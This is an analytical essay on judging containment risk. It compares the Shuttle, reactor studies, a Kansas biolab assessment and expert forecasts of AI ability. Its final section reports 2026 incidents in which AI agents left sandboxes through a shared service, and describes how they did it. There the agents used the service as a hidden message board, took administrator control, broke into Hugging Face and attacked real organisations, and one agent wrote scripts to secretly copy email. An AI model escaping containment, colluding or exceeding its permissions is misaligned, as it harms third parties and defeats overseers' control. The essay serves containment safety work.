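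NASA's range safety officer, who had to plan for rockets going astray, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

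Estimating risk from past failures also takes judgement, because it requires deciding which rockets are similar enough to the Shuttle's to count. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. He then doubled the rate because each Shuttle had two boosters. Each adjustment is debatable, but none would have brought the estimate near 1 in 100,000.

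A count of past losses also includes causes that nobody has thought of. Feynman describes investigations of the boosters, main engines and onboard computers, but nobody made a similar study of the orbiter or the external fuel tank. In 2003 foam from the tank damaged Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry. An estimate based only on faults in the parts Feynman discusses would not have included this cause.

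The engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance that the main engines would cause a mission failure. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA never lost a Shuttle to an engine failure in 135 flights, but that doesn't settle which estimate was right. The chance of such a record would be 64% if the risk per flight were 1 in 300, and 99% if it were 1 in 10,000.

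Feynman was most critical of how officials treated warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints. Officials pointed out that the erosion was only a third as deep as a cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, and called this "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended them to erode at all, so any erosion meant that people did not understand how the seals behaved.

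NASA loosened its standard for engine turbine blades in a similar way. The original rule required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. After inspectors found cracks at 1,375 seconds of running time, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Eventually officials counted a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed yet.

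An AI developer could make the same mistake by deciding, after an agent leaves its sandbox and does nothing harmful, that only harmful exits count as breaches. The record would still show no breaches, although the sandbox had not worked as designed. It would be safer to define a breach before the first run and investigate every exit.

A long record like the Shuttle's is harder to build for AI. NASA flew much the same design for 30 years, and the physics of hot gas and rubber did not change between launches. Several years of AI runs, however, will cover a series of models with very different abilities.

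### Reactors, and which accidents to count

Nuclear regulators have used expert elicitation more formally. In its 1990 study NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated how often accidents would damage the cores of reactors at five American power plants. In such an accident the fuel overheats and may melt, but the building around the reactor can still contain the radioactive material.

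Seven panels of 3 to 10 specialists estimated uncertain inputs, such as how often the seals on coolant pumps fail, rather than this frequency itself. Analysts then calculated the frequency with a computer model that combined the panels' answers with equipment data. One panel considered questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that were closer to those about a sandbox, including the pressure at which a containment structure would fail.

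The specialists first practised on questions with known answers, then had one to four months to prepare. They explained their methods to each other but did not share their numbers, and nearly all gave their estimates in private. The analysts weighted all the specialists' estimates equally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, which summarises the elicitation, calls the process time-consuming and expensive. The analysts reserved it for important questions they could not settle with data and ordinary modelling. The Commission still sees a need for it. Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, recommend expert judgement where data are sparse or an issue is too complex to model accurately.

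According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, a later part of the study, the top of each plant's 90% range was 10 to 100 times the bottom. The median for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi was about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but the top of its range was above 1 in 100,000. The Commission advised caution about any figure below 1 in 100,000 because the study had not considered every kind of accident, so the analysts themselves acknowledged the problem of the flawed argument.

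Those ranges also cover only accidents that begin inside the plant. In one of the study's examples, internal causes damage the core about once in 24,000 reactor-years, while earthquakes do so about once in 5,300. The second figure depends on which of two expert assessments of earthquake risk the analysts used. The Commission's staff considered both equally valid and reported results for each.

Such predictions are hard to check against experience, even after decades. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, an earlier American assessment, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in 1979, after roughly 200 more reactor-years of American operation. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that soon was about 1%. This is evidence that the estimate was too low, but it is only one accident.

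No American power reactor has suffered core damage since 1990, in roughly 3,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,200 per reactor-year on the rate of core damage. The record is consistent with a rate of 1 in 24,000, but also with a rate twenty times as high.

The worldwide record is longer, but people disagree about which accidents belong in it. Besides Three Mile Island, the main cases are Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

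| What to count | Approximate record | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each damaged reactor at the three sites | 5 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 |
| Each accident once | 3 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Each accident once, without Chernobyl | 2 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| American reactors only | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| American reactors since 1990 | 0 in 3,500 | At most 1 in 1,200 |

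There are reasonable arguments for each choice. Chernobyl's design was very different from Western designs, so someone assessing an American plant may want to exclude it. Counting Fukushima once makes sense for estimating how often disasters happen, but estimating the risk to each reactor requires counting all three meltdowns. Including prototypes would add the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966.

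It is less reasonable to exclude accidents because operators have since fixed the cause. Some fixes lower the risk, but an analyst who removes every accident with a known and corrected cause will end up with a clean record. AI developers will face the same temptation, since they can patch a sandbox within days of a breach. They should decide beforehand whether to count breaches involving old models, other companies' sandboxes and test environments.

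A reactor's calculated risk can also change without any change to the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compares two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but after recalculations it was only twice as likely. The plants may really differ, but a recalculation by itself doesn't make either of them safer.

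Even a widely used number may have little documented support. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that most current risk models assumed a 10% chance that a reactor's safety valve would fail to close again after releasing liquid. Literature searches traced the figure to somebody's judgement of the available data but did not find the supporting documentation. An estimate of how often monitors catch an escaping agent could easily have the same history, and developers might go on using it long after replacing both the monitor and the agent. They can avoid this by recording the expert's reasons and the version of the system she judged alongside the number.

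Incident reporting gives reactor analysts a large advantage. Valves, pumps and generators fail often enough for plants to collect statistics on them, so NUREG-1150 needed expert judgement for only some of its inputs. Experience has also revealed dangers that were missing from the 1975 study. When analysts added pump seal failures, their estimate of the frequency of small coolant leaks at the Surry plant in Virginia rose tenfold. The overall estimate for Surry still fell, partly because the plant had connected the safety systems of its two reactors so each could back up the other.

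AI companies could divide the work this way too. If they shared records of how often network settings were wrong, alerts went unanswered or monitors missed planted violations, experts would have to guess only the quantities that nobody can count. The figures would go out of date faster than those for valves, but a year-old figure would still be a better starting point than an undocumented guess.

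### A laboratory risk that fell from 70% to 0.11%

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is a high-containment laboratory for research on dangerous animal diseases. Before it was built, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk of an accidental release and asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the assessment.

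The first assessment, in 2010, put the chance that escaped foot-and-mouth virus would cause an outbreak within 50 years at about 70%. It estimated that an outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010). The second assessment, in 2012, put the chance of a release over 50 years at 0.11%, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The estimated yearly risk had fallen from about 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000, a factor of about 1,100.

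The first percentage is the chance of an outbreak through the two riskiest routes, while the second is the chance of a release through any of 142 events. Since an outbreak requires a release, a like-for-like comparison would show an even larger fall.

Supporters of the laboratory attributed the reduction in the estimates to improvements in its design, according to *NBAF assessment* (2012), a report by the local radio station KMAN. The reviewers wrote that more complete building plans "may explain some" of the reduction, but that questionable assumptions had also made the estimates artificially low. They did not say how much each contributed.

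Their findings still suggest that assumptions contributed a great deal to the lower figure. The new plans strengthened the building against tornadoes, but the assessors had not included this in their calculation, so it cannot explain the drop. The estimated risk from everyday operations also fell much further than the total. A Kansas State University official told KBIA (2012) that the risk over 50 years was 0.008% excluding tornadoes and earthquakes, which is about 1 in 625,000 per year. Both routes behind the 70% figure, contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection, were part of everyday operations. For design alone to explain the change, the new plans would have had to make these operations about 15,000 times safer. That seems unlikely, especially as the first assessment had named human error as the most likely cause of a release.

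The reviewers objected that, in at least one pathway, the second assessment assumed with little justification that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers elsewhere. It also treated all events as independent, although one lapse can make another more likely, and it described its inputs as conservative when many looked optimistic. The reviewers warned that multiplying several such inputs, each too low by a factor of ten or more, produces a very large error. Three inputs that were each too low by a factor of ten would turn 1 in 46 into 1 in 46,000.

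The reviewers thought the assessors had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly by ignoring how well the building would withstand them. They found that the assessors had underestimated most other risks. The Council's reviewers in 2010 had also thought that the 70% estimate might be too low. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *National Research Council says evaluation of risks for biodefense facility in Manhattan* (2010), the first assessment left out the exposure of crowds at a nearby football stadium, animals at a veterinary college, and staff who moved between laboratories.

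The reviewers rejected the argument but not the laboratory itself. They agreed in *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2012 review, that the design could reduce the risk of a release, though they did not formally judge the building's engineering. According to KCUR, committee chair Greg Baecher told reporters that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political or policy decision. Reviewers of an AI safety case can likewise reject its argument without predicting that the sandbox will fail.

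The assessors also relied on emergency plans that they expected other people to complete before the laboratory opened. A safety case for an AI system would have the same weakness if it relied on monitoring that the company intended to install later. The Kansas reviewers did have leverage that AI reviewers lack, because Congress had frozen construction money until the National Research Council finished its review. But the law required the reviewers only to complete the review, not to approve the assessment.

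The laboratory now exists, but its record will be too short for a long time to tell which estimate was closer. Even if the 2010 estimate were right, the laboratory would have an 89% chance of going five years without an outbreak. By the rule of three, it would take about 125 outbreak-free years to rule that estimate out.

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright in England, where a public research institute and a vaccine company both worked with the virus. Both had government licences for this work, so officials had accepted their containment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later concluded that the virus had probably escaped through faulty drains. Approved containment can therefore fail because of pipes outside the laboratory, just as an AI sandbox can fail because of a service it is connected to.

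One release isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because comparable laboratories are few and differ in age and design. But it makes 1 in 46,000 per year look optimistic as a general figure. At that rate, ten such laboratories operating for 50 years each would together have only about a 1% chance of a release. A newer building could be much safer than Pirbright was, but its owner would need evidence for that, including evidence about how its staff behave.

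The absence of an adversary is the feature of these cases that carries over least to AI. Both Kansas assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious threats, and a virus does not look for a way out. Suppose containment has 100 possible exits and one is open. An accident that tests one exit at random gets through 1% of the time, so making open exits rarer reduces the risk. A system that can try all 100 without being stopped will always get through, so a low failure rate measured from accidents is very weak evidence that the same barriers would contain it.

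## Forecasts by AI and biosecurity experts compared with results

An AI system that tries to escape a sandbox will succeed only if it is skilled enough, so anyone who judges the sandbox is also forecasting what the system will be able to do. A reviewer who underestimates a new model may approve barriers that were only strong enough for the previous one. Researchers have compared many forecasts of AI capabilities with results and found some far too high and others far too low.

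### A trial with 153 novices

The cleanest comparison of forecasts with results comes from biology. Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, but a model's written answers don't show whether a beginner could use them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran to test this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with very little instruction. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

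The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people without models completed all three, as did four of the 77 people with models.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The survey was a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores forecasts. The trial's planners had also assumed two success rates when deciding how many people to recruit.

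| Source of the figure | Success with internet only | Success with language models as well |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap for people with language models. If their true success rate had been 27%, four or fewer successes out of 77 would occur about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen only about 0.3% of the time. The 12% forecast for people without models may have been right, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

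It is less certain how far the forecasters overestimated the help that models give. Taken at face value, their overall medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured ratio was 0.79, but with only nine successes, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecast ratio of 2.25 is within both ranges, near the high end.

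The virologists' medians imply a ratio of only 1.33, which is close to the pooled estimate. Their main error was expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed without a model. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for newcomers, but they can also overestimate the difficulty. The planners expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of beginners without a model managed it. The other two core tasks were much harder than the planners had expected.

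The differences between the groups of forecasters are also less certain than they appear in the table. If virologists didn't differ from everyone else, a gap as large as the one in their forecasts for people with models would still arise about 6.5% of the time. The figure is about 24% for superforecasters compared with all the experts. Neither result meets the usual 5% standard. Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample at random many times, and the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call the order robust, but it may have changed in almost a quarter of the draws, and all these comparisons depend on one trial.

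Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result and each other's forecasts. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, their median forecast for people with models was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. Despite this close agreement, the result would fall in that range only about 18% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 7% and the group again had 77 people. The forecasters may also have anchored on the first result, since they expected only 11% by 2030. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a repeat.

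### Tests that models passed years early

Experts made the opposite error about models' performance on a written test. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when language models would reach certain abilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match that team only after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

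The same model was among those that novices could use in the laboratory trial. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how well models like o3 would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how many novices would succeed with their help. Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not know enough to notice the errors. Participants in both halves of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

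The institute's experts also estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched the top team on the virology test. When Parry and colleagues asked their own panel about such an outbreak, o3 had already matched that team, but the median was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. Still, people's predictions of how a test score would change their risk estimates may differ from the estimates others give once a model has achieved it. AI companies that decide in advance which scores will trigger stricter containment should ask their reviewers to reassess the risk when a model reaches one.

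Forecasts about AI in general show a similar lag. In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, with some short-term questions that it could score later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
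|---|---:|---:|
| Observed score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Observed score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Observed score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are not four independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all of them.

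Some forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress even after seeing several years of rapid advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel on AI has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

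That miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. The set also changes over time. The institute counts the best score on any version, so an unusually easy version can raise the record but a hard one can't lower it.

A newer forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR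 published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos three days before the survey closed. The final result isn't due until the end of 2026, but the medians will be right only if progress almost stops.

### Forecasters who came close

Some people have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people who mostly found it through social media and a newsletter. They expected fast progress: half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were often close:

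| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts' reference score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
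| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasting error on Cybench is the most worrying for containment, because Cybench tests the skills closest to those a system would use against a sandbox. The forecasters expected the best model to fail on 38% of the puzzles, but it failed on only 18%. Epoch AI infers from the reasons some forecasters gave that many didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. A reviewer who relies on published scores has to consider that companies may be withholding high ones.

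Sometimes the measured result is in doubt. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that flawed problems had held scores on SWE-bench Verified near 80%. But OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so the forecast of 88% may have been a better estimate of the models' ability than the measured scores suggest.

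The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI may raise a grade merely because it can't rule out a danger, so the higher grade doesn't show that novices succeeded with a model's help. Compared with the laboratory trial's results, forecasters seem to have overestimated how much models help with biological tasks.

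### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial, but worse than experts on all four AI benchmarks from the 2022 tournament. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. These mixed results may be because superforecasters usually expect less change. This would have helped them in the trial and on two climate technologies, where both groups overestimated progress, experts by more. For example, direct capture from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

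The explanation doesn't account for every forecast. When the institute asked in 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Perhaps superforecasters had learned from their earlier errors, but a developer can't assume that they will always give lower estimates of a model's abilities than experts do.

In the tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Someone who predicted every month that no agent would escape from its sandbox might score just as well until the first escape. Organisers who score containment reviewers should therefore compare them with such a rule, and include questions on which the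 rule often fails, such as the results of red-team attacks.

A good short-term record is also little help in deciding whose long-term view to trust. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophic risk. Cotra, who doubts that securing test environments is enough, came third of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. Her ranking is a good reason to take her expectations about next year's models seriously, but it doesn't establish that she is right about test environments.

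Skilled general forecasting may soon be easy to get. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A developer could use such a system to get frequent forecasts of what its next model will do, but would still need someone who knows how the developer's own barriers work.

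### Why no single correction works

Simply raising experts' forecasts would not reliably correct them, because experts do not always expect too little. Doubling them would have brought the forecast for the programming problems from 14% to 28%, closer to the result of at least 33%, and would have made the forecast for AI companies' revenue almost exactly right. But it would have raised the forecast for novices with language models from 27% to 54%, about ten times the measured rate.

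Raising forecasts of test scores and lowering forecasts of practical effects would not always make them more accurate. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath needed no correction, and people greatly underestimated revenue, which is a practical effect. The case for lowering forecasts of practical help also depends mostly on one trial with nine successes.

A reviewer can't be sure in advance whether she is overestimating or underestimating a new model's abilities, but for a sandbox, underestimating them is usually the worse error. It would therefore make sense to judge the sandbox against abilities well above the median forecast. For example, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030, almost twice the median expert's forecast.

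### From ability to barriers

In the laboratory trial, strong test scores led to little practical success because a beginner had to understand the model's advice, notice its mistakes and carry it out by hand. An AI agent inside a sandbox can run its own commands and see at once whether they worked, so the gap between a model's test scores and what it can do to a sandbox may be much smaller than the gap in the trial.

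Even a perfect forecast of test scores would give a reviewer only a small part of what she needs to judge containment. If she knew that the next model would solve 82% of the Cybench puzzles, she would still not know whether her sandbox had a flaw the model could use, or how often the model would try to leave. Every puzzle has a solution because its author put one there, but a sandbox may have no usable flaw, or it may have an open connection that a much weaker model could find.

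The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its panel about harm from AI, but its main questions on the subject aren't about whether barriers hold. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An agent could break out of its sandbox many times without causing harm on that scale. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them. A question about breaches would need equally careful wording to make clear, for example, whether an agent that reaches the internet through another company's service has left its sandbox.

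In these studies, experts came closest to judging a barrier when they answered a question about safeguards in the 2025 biorisk survey. They put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Like the 272 experts in the Delphi study, they believed that precautions would remove much of the risk. The laboratory trial couldn't test that belief, because its participants used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

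## What the AI containment failures of 2026 show about earlier judgements

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly left environments that people had treated as closed. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far on judgements about AI containment itself, but a breach alone doesn't show that an expert was wrong. An expert may have examined the barriers and overestimated them, but it may also be that no expert was asked, or that someone gave a warning and others didn't act on it. Public documents support different explanations for different incidents, and sometimes more than one for the same incident.

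### A sandbox that OpenAI had tested

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. But they could install software from a shared internal service that could reach the internet.

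According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated this sandbox", so someone had judged it adequate. OpenAI doesn't say who that was, what the tests were or how likely they thought a breach was. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service.

At least one OpenAI engineer had considered a very similar danger. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference on 1 July that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it runs on. He recommended a strong form of isolation, which he said would make escape harder but not impossible. After the incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to use that form of isolation, which suggests that some had been running without it. Expert judgement of a design can therefore be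 correct but still mislead people about a sandbox that doesn't fully use that design.

### Warnings from May to July

The agents had been testing the boundary for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet that it couldn't reach, and tried and failed to get them through the shared service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet.

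OpenAI reconstructed most of this afterwards, but staff saw parts of it at the time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

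On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. But the on-call staff had identified the message board a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Whoever approved the restart seems to have judged whether the service was repaired. They also needed to ask how the agents would respond to the repair, because some agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the unintended message board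 and internet access were available.

### The victim noticed first

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

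OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 19 July, when agents were taking control of part of its research infrastructure. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI thus identified its agents as the likely attackers 9 days after the break-in began, 12 days after the agents regained internet access, and 55 days after 26 May.

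The scale became clear only later, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only 1% to 6% of them used the board, if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. A reviewer who had tested agents one at a time could have measured a low rate of attacks and still badly misjudged what they would do once they began communicating.

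The tasks also made escape attempts more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent, so it rarely gave up. Reviewers who examined only the network would have missed this combination of persistent agents and tasks they could not solve.

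OpenAI believes better monitoring would have helped. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. It says the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors used in its retrospective reviews after learning what to look for, so the claim may partly reflect hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, and on 27 June they had decided not to stop it.

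### Tests that nobody had properly isolated

Other breaches began with a much simpler setup mistake. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that over about six months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in security tests overseen by the Israeli company Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had not set up the isolation as intended. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted the safeguards.

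Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, each in an evaluation that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes what the models did:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after trying and failing to abort.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target but got into a real one with a similar name, where it copied users' data and erased records.
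- A research model that Anthropic used only internally broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, then withdrew.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

Bloomberg does not say which of these four tests Irregular oversaw, or what Meta's and Google's models did. Its report supports the narrower conclusion that Irregular's mistakes contributed to at least one incident at each of the four developers. Those incidents do not include the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that evaluation itself.

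Lahav's admission is more believable because it counts against his own company, but he also presents the failure as small and already fixed. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. Noticing the problem took longer, since Anadolu Agency reported that the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, on 30 July, went back to April. Lahav has published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone checked the isolation before the tests started. Trying to load an outside web page from the test machine might have revealed the mistake.

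These cases are also weaker evidence about the models' intentions than the Hugging Face attack is. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* points out that people had told some of the models that they were in a simulation. A model that believes this has less reason to hold back. Agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, often recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task.

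It is less clear whether tests by the UK's AI Security Institute involved a containment failure. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during those tests. Hindustan Times counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute has argued that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking skills. If it deliberately gave these models such access, the mistaken judgement was about how they would use it.

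### Breaches after the July alarm

After July, nobody at a leading AI company could reasonably assume that agents would stay contained. On 26 August OpenAI described new controls designed to stop a single compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet on its own. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot.

OpenAI reacted much faster this time. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the affected run, and the 11-day training pause described earlier seems to have started the same day. Press reports don't identify who approved that training environment or establish whether it already had the new controls. But OpenAI's agents found more previously unknown ways out during the pause, so its staff had missed other weaknesses besides the one behind the September breach.

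OpenAI was meanwhile disclosing more AI misbehaviour, not all of which involved breaking through a barrier. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company published six further incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

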